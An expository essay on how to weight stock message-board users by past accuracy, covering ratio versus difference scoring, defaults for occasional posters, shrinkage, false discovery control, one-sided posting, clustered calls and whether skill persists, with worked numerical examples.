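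One solution comes from citation analysis, where *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) divides each paper's citations by the average for its field. If no paper in a field has any citations, it defines 0/0 as 1, so every paper there counts as average. Suppose the switcher posts on a fifth day when the whole board is wrong. Scoring that day as 1 gives a coefficient of 1.53, scoring it as 0 gives 1.33, and leaving it out keeps the coefficient at 1.67. Leaving it out seems best, because a day when everyone was wrong doesn't show which forecasters are better.

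Days when the user is silent matter more, since most users don't post every day. On those days, Total(u, s, i) is zero, so the user's own hit rate is undefined. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard define N as the number of days in the period whose comments they used. On a literal reading, N is the same for everyone and a silent day adds nothing to the sum, so being silent counts the same as being wrong. But N could also mean the number of days on which that user posted.

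The choice can double a coefficient. Suppose the switcher had posted only on the first two days, earning 1.33 + 4 = 5.33.

| Treatment of the two silent days | Switcher's coefficient |
|---|---|
| Leave them out (N = 2) | 2.67 |
| Score them as average (1 each, N = 4) | 1.83 |
| Score them as zero (N = 4) | 1.33 |

Scoring days without a post as zero makes the coefficient depend partly on how often someone posts. A user who posts on 5 of 15 days and is right every time, always with a 75% majority, gets 0.44. Leaving those days out can overrate people who rarely post, because a user whose only post is a lucky minority call can get a coefficient of 4.

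Forecasting platforms often choose the middle option. On Metaculus, where members give probabilities for future events, a skipped tournament question scores 0, which is the average score by construction (Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*). *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) discusses a similar rule, which assumes that forecasters agree with the community's median forecast until they make their own. That rule removes the incentive to pick easy questions, but it also makes forecasters who see a bad median and say nothing share in its errors. The middle option seems reasonable for stock boards too, since it pulls occasional posters' coefficients towards 1 and leaves those of regulars almost unchanged.

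### The default of one half

Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard used the calculated coefficient only for users who had made more comments than the average user. Everyone else got ½.

The coefficient is scaled so that the average comment gets 1, so a default of ½ gives new and occasional users half the mean weight. On the example board, users with no record therefore count for less than the constant bull, who gets 0.67 despite a record that shows no skill. A default of ½ would be natural for an unknown user if the coefficient were a hit rate, since it would mean "no better than a coin".

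The default of ½ probably applies to most users, because posting is so uneven that most people post less than the average. On StockTwits, the busiest 20% of users wrote 90% of the messages. If 100 users wrote 1,000 comments in those proportions, the overall average would be 10 comments each. The busiest 20 users would average 45 and the other 80 would average 1.25, so nearly all of those 80 would get ½.

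This brings back some of the lean that the division removed. Suppose 30 bulls and 10 bears post on one day, and half of each group have the default weight of 0.5. The bulls' weights add up to 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.67 = 17.5, and the bears' to 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 = 12.5, so the index is 17.5/30, or 0.58. If everyone had the default, the index would be 0.75, the same as the plain count. Raising the default to 1 would be fairer to newcomers, but it would raise the index in the first case to 0.63, because newcomers' votes lean the same way as everyone else's and would count for more. No single default can fix this, since the lean is in the calls themselves.

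The cut-off is also abrupt. If the average is 10 comments, someone who always predicts a fall gets a coefficient of 0.5 with 10 comments and 2.0 with 11. Because the threshold is a number of comments rather than days, someone who writes 11 comments in one afternoon passes it with a record based on a single price move.

Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard considered the carmaker's coefficients unreliable because the stock was popular at the time and attracted many passing users, whom they had little data to score. They trusted the bank's coefficients more, since its commenters stayed much the same. They also note that they calculated each coefficient once and never updated it. A smoother default would be shrinkage, as in a stock-picking game that Velic, Grzinic and Padavic (2013) describe in *Wisdom of Crowds Algorithm for Stock Market Predictions*, which pulls the accuracy of players with fewer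 than 100 picks towards the mean.

### Subtracting the crowd hit rate

A simple alternative is to subtract the crowd's hit rate each day instead of dividing by it. When 75% of the board is bullish, a correct call with the majority scores 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and a correct call against it scores +0.75. As with the ratio, correct calls against the majority score more. But a wrong call now loses 0.25 if it was with the majority and 0.75 if it was against it, so a bear loses as much on a rising day as they gain on a falling one.

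| Measure | Constant bull | Constant bear | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Average of daily ratios | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Average of daily differences | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Ratio of period totals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Subtraction gives the two one-sided posters a score of 0 and the switcher a higher score. If users post on the same days, it lowers their scores by the same total, so they rank by hit rate. It still adjusts for how hard the days were to predict when users post on different ones.

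Researchers who score forecasting tournaments mostly use subtraction to compare scores with a baseline. They usually start from the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast's Brier score with that of the local crowd median, taken from the previous 11 forecasts by different people. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty.

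*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. On the example board the spread is the same every day, so dividing by it changes only the units. But on a board that is 95% bullish, a bear would gain or lose about 4.4 standard deviations a day, compared with 1.7 on the 75% bullish example board, so a few lopsided days could dominate a short record.

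Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, so this score is also based on a ratio. Unlike the 2019 formula, however, it multiplies the ratios when the logarithms are added up, as the traders' wealth does, so it doesn't favour contrarians in the same way.

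Subtraction also makes it easier to leave a user's own comments out of the crowd hit rate, which matters on small boards. Otherwise, a user who writes half the comments is partly compared with themselves. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which several AI language models make forecasts and bet on them. In a standard scheme, a forecaster's payoff is the bet multiplied by the gap between the forecaster's score and the group's average. The paper replaces that average with a baseline that excludes the forecaster, so forecasters can't change their own benchmark. On a stock board, the same change works with subtraction but often fails with division. If one bear is right and everyone else is wrong, the others' hit rate is zero, so the bear's difference is +1 but the ratio is infinite.

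Subtraction has two drawbacks. Differences can be negative, so they must be adjusted before they can serve as weights, most simply by adding 1. Subtraction also still favours forecasters who lean towards the direction in which the price moved more often. If the price had risen on 60% of days, the constant bull would have averaged +0.05 and the constant bear −0.15. One-sided posters therefore need a separate correction, but this distortion is much smaller than a threefold gap between two people with the same hit rate.

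### Dividing totals for the whole period

Another option is to divide the user's hit rate for the whole period by the crowd's, which takes only one division. The bull and the bear both get 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the switcher gets 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5.

Citation researchers have debated this same choice. The Leiden institute where Waltman and colleagues worked had for years divided a research group's total citations by the total expected for its fields. Critics wanted to calculate a ratio for each paper and then average those ratios, and Waltman and colleagues came to agree. They show that the ratio of totals is an average of the separate ratios that gives more weight to papers with high expected citation counts.

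For stock calls, the expected value is the crowd hit rate, so using period totals gives more weight to days when most people were right. The bear's daily ratios of 0, 4, 0 and 4 get weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, which makes their weighted average 1 and removes the bonus for being right in the minority.

Waltman and colleagues object that ratios of totals can be inconsistent, and this can happen with forecasters too. Suppose one user gets half their comments right on a day when 20% of the crowd is right, a ratio of 2.5. Another gets all of theirs right on a day when 50% of the crowd is right, a ratio of 2. Both then get everything wrong on a day when 40% of the crowd is right. Dividing each user's total by the crowd's total for the same days gives the first user 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and the second 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, so their order reverses even though they did equally badly on the last day.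 Averaging the daily ratios keeps the first user ahead, 1.25 to 1.

*CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) defends totals for a different purpose, which is to compare a group's whole output with what one would expect from a set of papers of the same size and mix. The equivalent for a forecaster is to compare their number of right calls with the number the average commenter would have made on the same days. This seems a sensible way to assess a track record.

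The case for averaging ratios is also weaker here than for citations. A paper's field is fixed before anyone cites it, whereas a day's crowd hit rate depends on how the price then moves. On a bullish board, that rate is low on exactly the days when the bears are right, so averaging daily ratios repeatedly gives the highest scores to bearish forecasts.

Very small denominators make this worse. Waltman and colleagues warn that a new paper can get a very high ratio from one or two citations if hardly anything in its group has been cited yet. On a stock board, a right call on a day when only 2% of comments were right scores 50. Averaged over 15 days, that call adds 3.3 to a user's coefficient, while a user who was right on all 15 days, always with a 75% majority, would have a coefficient of only 1.33.

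A drawback of period totals is that if every user has the same divisor, it cancels out of the weighted index, and the result is the same as weighting users by their plain hit rates. The board's lean then stays in the index, which would again be 0.75 for the 75 bulls and 25 bears. Differences with 1 added also leave the lean in the index. It is probably better to accept this and handle the lean separately, by comparing the index with its own usual level, than to use one number to measure both the board's bias and the user's skill.

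### Pooling several stocks

Fifteen days is a very short record, and combining a user's calls on several stocks would provide more data. The simplest way is to add up all the comments before dividing, but this removes the adjustment for difficulty, which was the reason for dividing. Busy boards then dominate the crowd's hit rate, and every right call counts the same. Suppose stock X rises and 300 of its 400 comments are right, while stock Y falls and only 10 of its 40 are right. Calculated separately, a right call is worth 1.33 on X and 4 on Y. The pooled crowd hit rate is 310/440, or 70%, which makes a right call on either stock worth 1.42.

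Calculating the ratios for each stock and then averaging them avoids this, but the results still depend on which boards people post on. For the same four price moves, a constant bear gets 2.0 on the 75% bullish board and 1.0 on an evenly split one. Two bears with the same hit rate could therefore get very different weights just because they follow different stocks.

Differing base rates cause a further problem, which weather forecasters know well. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands with different climates and unpredictable weather. The forecasts for each island are random draws from its usual range of temperatures. They show no skill when each island is scored separately, but appear skilful when they are pooled and compared with the average climate of both islands. This apparent skill increases with the difference between the climates.

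Stocks can differ in their base rates, as those islands do. If one stock rises on 70% of days and another on 30%, a user who is always bullish on the first and always bearish on the second will be right 70% of the time. Against the pooled base rate of 50%, that looks like considerable skill, but the user has only repeated the call that each stock's base rate favoured. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately and then averaging the scores, weighted by the number of forecasts. For a user who follows several stocks, that means subtracting each stock's benchmark from the user's score on that stock before combining the results.

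## Correcting for luck, one-sided posting and changing markets

A user can do well on any of these measures by luck. Suppose 10,000 people each make 20 calls by tossing a coin. Each person has a 0.59% chance of getting at least 16 right, so about 59 of them will have a hit rate of 80% or more.

If 100 of the 10,000 were real forecasters who were right 60% of the time, only about five of them would get 16 or more right. A researcher who picked everyone with at least 16 right would select about 64 people, nearly all of them coin-tossers, and their next calls would be right about 51% of the time. The pattern is similar on StockTwits, where Zhou and colleagues found that users with over 80% accuracy in their last 20 posts were right only 54.0% of the time afterwards.

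### Requiring a minimum record

Luck matters less in longer records. Of 10,000 forecasters who guess by tossing a coin, about 2,500 will be right at least 60% of the time over 20 calls, but only about 284 over 100 calls and probably none over 400.

But few users make that many calls. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) measured the records of 29,475 StockTwits users. The median user had written 52 posts, and a user at the 90th percentile had written 289. Only 23% of all posts took a side, so at that rate those two users would have made about 12 and 66 calls. A minimum of 100 calls would therefore exclude more than nine users in ten. It would exclude a smaller share of calls, because the busiest users write most of the posts.

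Bar-Haim, Dinur and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and Following Expert Investors in Stock Microblogs*, used a much lower minimum. They scored only bullish posts, and compared each user's right and wrong calls with the numbers expected from the base rate, which is the share of all posts that preceded a rise. Both expected numbers had to be at least 5, so a user needed at least ten calls if the base rate was 50%. The number of right calls then had to exceed the expected number by enough to pass a chi-square test at the 5% level. With 20 calls and a 50% base rate, 15 right is enough to pass, and about 207 of the 10,000 coin-tossers would get at least that many.

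Zhou and colleagues require an expert to have been right on at least 80% of the last 20 posts and at least 65% of all posts over the past two years. The two-year requirement has no minimum number of posts, so it adds nothing for a user with only 20 posts, who has already met it by getting 16 right. It is much harder to meet by luck with a longer record. A coin-tosser with 80 earlier posts who got 16 of the last 20 right would also need at least 49 of the earlier 80, which has a chance of about 3%. These strict requirements reduce coverage, and the chosen users' calls covered only about 4% of stock-days.

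### Testing thousands of users at once

A test at the 5% level is designed for one user. When a researcher applies it to 10,000 users with no skill, about 250 will look significantly good and 250 significantly bad. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 users and 20 calls each, a user would have to get all 20 right to pass. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of doing so.

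False discovery control allows for some lucky users among those chosen, and estimates how many there are. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, applied it to 2,076 American funds. They measured skill by alpha, the return left after allowing for a fund's exposure to broad market factors.

The method uses each fund's p-value, the chance that a fund with no skill would have a record at least as far from average. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for funds with no skill and are close to 0 for very good or very bad funds, so nearly all the p-values above 0.6 should belong to funds with no skill. Dividing the share of funds with p-values above 0.6 by 0.4 gives the share of all funds that have no skill. Multiplying that share by half the significance level gives the proportion of all funds that look good by luck.

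Barras and colleagues give an example based on their results, in which 75% of funds have no skill, 23% are bad and 2% are good. At the 10% significance level, 5.6% of funds look good. Luck accounts for 3.75% of all funds (0.75 × 5%), or two-thirds of those that look good.

This needs a small change for forecasters, because the number of right calls is a whole number. With 100 calls each, 51.6% of coin-tossers get between 47 and 53 right, and all of these have p-values above 0.6. Dividing that 51.6% by 0.4 would put the share of users with no skill at 129%, so the divisor should be 0.516 instead. If 4,130 of 10,000 users get between 47 and 53 calls right, about 8,000 have no skill.

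About 227 of those 8,000 will get at least 60 right by luck. If 500 users on the board have reached 60, roughly 45% of them are false discoveries. Raising the bar to 65 cuts the expected number of lucky users to 14. But a forecaster whose true accuracy is 60% has a 54% chance of reaching 60 and only an 18% chance of reaching 65, so the higher bar also removes two-thirds of the good forecasters who would have reached 60.

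A second problem, described by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, is that skilled funds often have high p-values too, because returns are noisy. In their simulations, the method classed 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having no skill. Adding more funds didn't help, which they compare to weighing more people on a biased scale. Longer records did help, but slowly.

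Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019), in a reply also titled *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found a much smaller bias with other reasonable settings, and an even smaller one with data up to 2018. For stock forecasters, though, the pessimistic figure looks about right. Of users who are right 55% of the time, about 34% would get between 47 and 53 calls right out of 100, so the method would count about 65% of them (0.34/0.516) as having no skill. Reliably detecting a 55% forecaster with a standard 5% significance test takes nearly 800 calls, or about three years of daily calls.

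Later methods try to find some of these missed forecasters. *Mutual funds conditional performance free of data snooping bias* uses funds' characteristics as extra evidence and detects more of the skilled ones. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) lets the researcher decide how many misses are acceptable for each false discovery. A weighted index can probably tolerate more false discoveries than following one person can, since the errors of several unskilled forecasters partly cancel out.

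### Shrinkage

Selection rules treat a user as either an expert or a nobody. Shrinkage keeps everyone but pulls each measured hit rate towards the average, and it pulls short records harder. The usual version adds imaginary calls to the record:

shrunk hit rate = (right calls + *k* · *m*) / (all calls + *k*)

Here *m* is the average hit rate and *k* is the number of imaginary calls. With *m* = 50% and *k* = 100, everyone starts with 50 right calls and 50 wrong ones. The same formula follows from assuming that true hit rates have a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This assumption is called the prior, and *k* is its strength. With these values, the prior implies that about two-thirds of users have true hit rates between 45% and 55%.

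| Record | Measured hit rate | Laplace correction | Prior worth 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| 9 out of 10 | 90% | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| 120 out of 200 | 60% | 59.9% | 56.7% |

The Laplace correction adds one right call and one wrong one to each user's record, but it still wrongly ranks a user with one lucky call above someone with 120 right out of 200. In effect, it assumes that every true hit rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which is far too wide a range for next-day price calls.

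Hill and Ready-Campbell applied a Laplace correction to hit rates on CAPS, where members with a single pick had caused spikes at 0% and 100%. They concluded from the corrected distribution that some members really were better at predicting direction. But the spread of corrected hit rates alone can't show skill, because coin-tossers' hit rates would also vary after the correction.

With shrinkage, a good newcomer's estimated accuracy rises slowly. If the prior is worth 100 calls, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time will have an estimate of about 55% after 100 calls and 58% after 400. A weaker prior would let the estimate rise faster, but would also give more weight to lucky streaks.

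### How strong should the prior be?

Hit rates vary across users partly because users differ and partly because of luck. We can estimate how much users differ because we know how much variation luck produces. If each user made *n* calls and the average hit rate is *m*, the variance from luck is about *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*.

Suppose 1,000 users have made 50 calls each, with an average hit rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. The total variance is 0.086² = 0.0074, and luck accounts for 0.25/50 = 0.0050. This leaves 0.0024 for real differences, a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The strength of the prior is then

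*k* = *m*(1 − *m*) / (variance of true hit rates) − 1 = 0.25/0.0024 − 1 ≈ 103.

The result is sensitive to the measured standard deviation. If it were 7.2 points instead of 8.6, *k* would be over 1,300, and the user with 120 right out of 200 would get an estimate of only 51.3%. If it were below 7.1 points, there would be no sign of real differences between users, and everyone should get the average. Estimating *k* therefore takes many users, ideally with similar numbers of calls or with a calculation that allows for each user's *n*.

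A single beta curve may also be the wrong shape. Kakhbod and colleagues allowed for three groups of users, with positive, zero and negative alpha. They treated each user's measured alpha as the true alpha plus a random error, then found the mix of groups that best fitted all the users. In the best fit, 28% were skilled, 17% were unskilled and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that anyone who followed those users' posts would earn less than the benchmark.

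Those shares are less dramatic than they look, because most of the antiskilled group belongs to a subgroup with an average alpha of −1.19% a month, and the model's assumed distribution puts half of that subgroup between zero and about −0.8%. The median user's alpha had a standard error of 2.86 points, which is too large to distinguish many of these users from unskilled ones.

Of the 29,475 users, 19.5% had alphas that differed significantly from zero at the 5% level, nearly four times the share expected from luck alone. But some of the tests were clearly unreliable. A t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) normally counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction, and here the values ranged from −8,637 to 4,328. The most likely cause is that some users made very few calls and had almost identical returns on them, which makes the standard error close to zero.

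### Users who always make the same call

Hit rates can also differ for reasons that are neither luck nor skill. Suppose half the users on a board always predict a rise, the other half always predict a fall, and the price rises on 60% of days. The first half will be right 60% of the time and the second half 40%, however long their records are. This gap would count as a wide spread of ability in the formula above, which would give a prior worth only 24 calls.

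The remedy is to work out how often each user would be right without skill. If a user is bullish on a share *b* of calls and the price rises on a share *U* of days, that figure is

*bU* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *U*).

This is the formula used earlier for the CAPS crowd, applied to one person. For *b* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.6, it gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%. The user's score is their accuracy minus this baseline.

| User, when the price rises on 60% of days | Bullish share | Hit rate | Expected without skill | Excess |
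|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bull | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Mostly bullish | 90% | 62% | 58% | +4 |
| Balanced | 50% | 58% | 50% | +8 |
| Constant bear | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

By hit rate, the balanced user is behind the constant bull. By excess, the balanced user is well ahead of everyone.

Another approach is to require accuracy in both rising and falling markets. Zhou and colleagues do this indirectly through their two-year accuracy threshold, reasoning that few stocks keep the same trend for that long. A user who always predicted a rise could pass only if the price rose on at least 65% of the days they posted. The threshold therefore excludes most one-sided posters, but it still gives the remaining users credit for mostly predicting the direction in which the price moved.

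A direct version would set a minimum hit rate for rising days and another for falling days. The two approaches are closely related:

excess = 2*U*(1 − *U*) × (hit rate on rising days + hit rate on falling days − 1)

A user who is always bullish is right on 100% of rising days and 0% of falling days, so the bracket is zero. Over 100 calls, the mostly bullish user in the table was right on 56 of the 60 rising days but only 6 of the 40 falling days. A rule requiring 50% accuracy on both would reject this user. Yet the price fell on 6 of the 10 days they called bearish, compared with 40% of all days. The excess score gives some credit for those rare but useful calls, which seems better for building an index.

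Bouadjenek and colleagues also compare each user's results with those expected if calls and prices were independent, but they use ratios. They divide the share of the user's calls that were bullish and followed by a rise by *bU*, and the share that were bearish and followed by a fall by (1 − *b*)(1 − *U*), then add the logarithms of the two ratios. A user whose calls are unrelated to prices scores zero.

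Like the trust coefficient, this score can greatly overrate a few unusual calls. Suppose *U* is 60%. A user who makes 98 bullish calls and 2 bearish ones, and is right on both bearish calls, scores 0.94. A user who makes 50 calls each way, and is right on 35 of the bullish calls and 25 of the bearish ones, scores only 0.38. Excess over the baseline ranks the second user higher, by 10 points to 2.4, which is more sensible. The ratio is also undefined for a user who never makes one of the two calls.

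Market-adjusted accuracy still needs to be compared with a baseline. In Bouadjenek and colleagues' StockTwits training data, stocks beat the S&P 500 in 50.0% of cases over 4 days, but in only 45.6% over 149 days. A forecaster who always predicted underperformance would have been right 54.4% of the time over the longer period.

A reasonable compromise is to calculate *U* from all trading days between the user's first and last calls on that stock. If the researcher used only the days on which the user posted, someone who posted "bullish" before ten rises and otherwise stayed silent would have a baseline of 100% and get no credit. Using the whole dataset would give too much credit to a user who always posts "bullish" and joined during a rally, because that user would beat the long-run average.

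### Fifty calls on one day

A user who calls 50 stocks bullish on Monday has mostly made one bet on Tuesday's market. If the results of any two calls have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for correlated voters gives 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2, so the 50 calls carry about as much information as three independent ones.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that such users can look like experts after one good day, so they require the last 20 posts to span at least five trading days. Of the minimums they tried, five days gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. The rule is still a weak safeguard. Suppose a user calls 16 stocks on one day and one stock on each of four other days, and the 16 calls are all right or all wrong together. One good day is then enough to reach 80% accuracy. Of 10,000 such users with no skill, about 5,000 would reach it by chance, compared with 59 if all their calls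 were independent.

The simplest correction is to give each day equal weight, however many calls the user made. Suppose a user gets 35 out of 50 calls right on one day, then makes one call on each of 20 other days and gets 9 right. The hit rate across all calls is 44/70, or 63%, but the average of the daily hit rates is (0.7 + 9)/21, or 46%. Averaging by day loses information when a user's calls on one day are separate judgements, such as a bullish call on one airline and a bearish call on another.

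Clustering by day keeps every call in the hit rate and corrects only the estimate of its uncertainty. For each day, the method takes the difference between the actual number of right calls and the number expected at the user's overall hit rate. It then divides the square root of the sum of the squared differences by the total number of calls to get the standard error.

Suppose a user makes 20 calls on each of ten days, getting 16 right on five of the days and 8 right on the other five. The hit rate is 120/200, or 60%. Each day's total differs from the expected 12 by 4, so grouping the calls by day gives a standard error of √(10 × 16)/200, or 6.3 percentage points. Treating the calls as independent would give 3.5 points. The hit rate is therefore only 1.6 standard errors above 50%, instead of 2.9.

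The clustered standard error matches that of 60 independent calls, so 60 is the number to use for shrinkage. With a prior worth 100 calls, this lowers the shrunken estimate from 56.7% to 53.8%. Even that may be too high, because ten days are too few for a dependable standard error. Horizons longer than a day need longer clusters because successive calls cover overlapping periods.

Users also share luck. If 10,000 users always predict that the same stock will rise, and it rises half the time, the average number with at least 16 correct predictions out of 20 is still 59. But they are all right or wrong together, so in most 20-day periods nobody reaches 16, and in about one period out of 169 all 10,000 do. After a strong month, many users on a board can therefore seem skilled because they all predicted a rise.

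Barras and colleagues were not very worried about correlation between mutual funds, whose unexplained returns had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.08. But Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that realistic correlations made the method's estimates about five times as variable. Results are probably more correlated among message-board users who read the same posts and make the same bullish calls than among fund managers. Subtracting each user's one-sided baseline removes some of this shared luck.

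### Old and recent calls

All of these corrections favour long records, but old calls may be a poor guide to a user's present ability. People change their methods, and a method can stop working when the market changes. Barras and colleagues found skill in 2.4% of five-year fund records but in only 0.6% of funds' lifetime records, which suggests that some managers do well for only a few years.

A fixed window counts recent calls in full and ignores the rest. Hill and Ready-Campbell used a search program to set the window for CAPS, which produced a window of about 61 days of picks. They also tried ranking members on the previous year and following the best of them for the next year. This worked poorly, and they blamed the age of the rankings. But the two methods differed in other ways, including how long they held each stock and how they scored members, so the comparison can't show how much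 the age of the records mattered.

Luck affects a user's score more when the window is short. For someone who makes one call a day, the standard error of a hit rate is 6.5 percentage points over 60 days and 3.2 over 250. A user's score can also change on a day when they post nothing, because an old call has dropped out of the window.

Exponential decay avoids the edge by making each call count a little less every day. With a daily factor of 0.99, a call loses half its weight in 69 days. The calculation needs only two running totals for each user:

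new total of right calls = 0.99 × old total + today's right calls
new total of calls = 0.99 × old total + today's calls

The shrinkage formula uses both totals directly. Hill and Ready-Campbell report that Gu and colleagues used a similar exponential average to update the weights of posters on Yahoo's message boards.

Decay limits how far a user's record can move their estimated accuracy away from the prior. For a user who makes one call every day, the second total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a prior worth 100 calls, the estimate for someone who is consistently right 60% of the time will therefore average no more than 55%, even after ten years. If a call loses half its weight in 20 days, the limit is about 52%. Faster decay makes sense only if skill changes that quickly.

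The riskiest choice is to calculate each user's weight once and never update it, as Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard did using at most 15 trading days of comments about the Tehran Stock Exchange. If the price fell on ten of 15 days, a user who always predicted a fall would have a hit rate of 67% and would keep the resulting weight even when the price recovered.

### Combining the corrections

A researcher should correct for one-sided posting and clustered calls before estimating the strength of the prior, because both widen the spread of hit rates. Suppose a user is right on 61% of 200 calls, 90% of them bullish, on a stock that rises on 60% of days. With the same mix of calls, a user with no skill would be right 58% of the time, so the excess is 3 percentage points. If clustering reduces the 200 calls to the equivalent of 60, and the prior has the weight of 100 calls, the final estimate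 is 3 × 60/160, or about 1.1 points above no skill.

| Bias | Symptom | Correction | Cost of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in short records | Hit rates near 0% and 100% among users with few calls | Shrinkage, or a minimum number of calls | Good newcomers gain weight slowly, or a minimum excludes most users |
| Testing many users | Hundreds of "significant" users even if nobody has skill | False discovery control | Misses many modestly skilled users and reduces coverage |
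| One-sided posting | Hit rate close to the share of rising or falling days | Excess over *bU* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *U*) | Depends on which days determine *U*, and leaves users who never switch with no score above zero |
| Many calls on one day | Most of the record comes from a few busy days | Daily averages, or standard errors clustered by day | Shrinks the effective record, and needs many separate days |
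| Luck shared between users | The number of apparent experts jumps after a strong month | One-sided baseline, and records that cover both rising and falling markets | A longer wait before anyone qualifies |
| Outdated records | High weights for users who did well only in an earlier market | Fixed window or exponential decay | Less evidence for each user, so more luck |

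## Whether forecasters with good records stay accurate

The corrections described so far help measure a user's past accuracy, but weighting users by it improves a forecast only if those who were more accurate in one period are also more accurate in the next. Otherwise, weighting gives some users more influence for no good reason and makes too little use of the others' votes.

The basic check is to rank users by their hit rates in one period, then measure the same users' hit rates in a later period. Suppose two boards each have 1,000 users, and each user makes 50 calls per period. On the first board, users' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, as in the earlier shrinkage example. On the second, all users make their calls by coin toss.

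| Rank in the first period | Users differ: first period | Users differ: next period | Coin-tossers: first period | Coin-tossers: next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 62% | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bottom fifth | 38% | 46% | 40% | 50% |

The top fifth of forecasters fall back toward the average on both boards, although nobody's ability has declined. On the board where forecasters differ in ability, the top fifth keep about a third of their lead, and weighting by past accuracy can use only that third.

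The two periods used to compare a forecaster's accuracy must not overlap, or the same lucky calls will count in both. It also helps if the market behaves differently in each period, because a forecaster who always predicts a rise can look skilled in two rising periods in a row.

### Later hit rates on StockTwits

Zhou and colleagues found that StockTwits users with good records kept very little of their lead in accuracy. Those with over 80% accuracy in their last 20 posts were later right only 54.0% of the time, and those with 80% accuracy over the past 40 days were later right 53.9% of the time.

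The lead over 50% shrank from 30 points to 4, so about an eighth of it remained. In the shrinkage formula, that matches a prior worth about 130 calls, since 20 / (20 + 130) = 0.13. If anything, the prior worth 100 calls in the earlier examples gave short records slightly too much weight.

Over a longer gap, even the 4 points disappeared. Zhou and colleagues looked at users who posted on more than 20 days in 2022 and were right over 80% of the time. In 2023, these users were right about 50% of the time. Users who had been right less than 20% of the time in 2022 were right nearly 50% of the time in 2023, so betting against them would not have helped either.

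One-sided posters probably explain part of this. Suppose a stock falls on 57% of days. Someone who predicts a fall every day has a 2.9% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, about five times the chance from guessing at random. American shares fell heavily in 2022 and rose in 2023, so many bears who looked like experts in the first year would have lost their advantage in the second.

Zhou and colleagues also used their data to test four published methods for finding experts, and none of the methods picked users who stayed reliable. Their own rule, which adds a two-year accuracy requirement, did much better, at 77%.

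### What a 54% hit rate is worth

Whether 54% shows any skill depends on the base rate and on the share of calls that were bullish. If the skill is real and a stock's daily returns follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a 54% chance of a rise corresponds to an average daily gain of about 0.2%. Trading costs of 0.2% to buy and sell would cancel that gain. Reliably distinguishing one such user from someone tossing a coin would take about 1,200 calls, or nearly five years of daily posting.

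An index can be more accurate than these users are individually if it combines their forecasts. If 101 independent users were each right 54% of the time, their majority would be right about 79% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about nine independent users, whose majority would be right about 60% of the time. That would still be a useful forecast, but few stocks attract forecasts from 101 such users on the same day.

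A hit rate also leaves out the size of the gains and losses. A user who is right 54% of the time, gaining 1% on each right call and losing 1.5% on each wrong one, loses an average of 0.15% per call. Another user could be right 45% of the time and still make money if the gains were large enough. For an index that predicts direction, the hit rate is the relevant measure, and evidence about profits is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

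### The finfluencer study

Kakhbod and colleagues used 72 million tweets to measure how well StockTwits users predicted returns. The tweets were posted between July 2013 and January 2017, according to a summary by the investment writer LeCompte. A Bloomberg program had scored each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A user's alpha was the average return over the 20 trading days after their positive and negative tweets, adjusted for broad market factors, with the sign reversed for negative tweets.

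Given the mix of users described earlier (28% skilled, 17% unskilled and 55% antiskilled), a user with a measured alpha of +3% a month and the median standard error has about a 43% chance of being skilled and about a 37% chance of being antiskilled. Even a result that looks excellent is therefore weak evidence of one person's skill, and fewer than 3% of users were unambiguously skilled.

The share of users in each group also depends heavily on the horizon. When Kakhbod and colleagues used returns over one trading day, about 18% of users were skilled, 54% unskilled and 28% antiskilled. These figures are more relevant to a next-day index, which would have fewer skilled forecasters to draw on. Some of the 54% may have skill that one day's returns are too noisy to reveal, since the researchers found that longer horizons separated the groups better.

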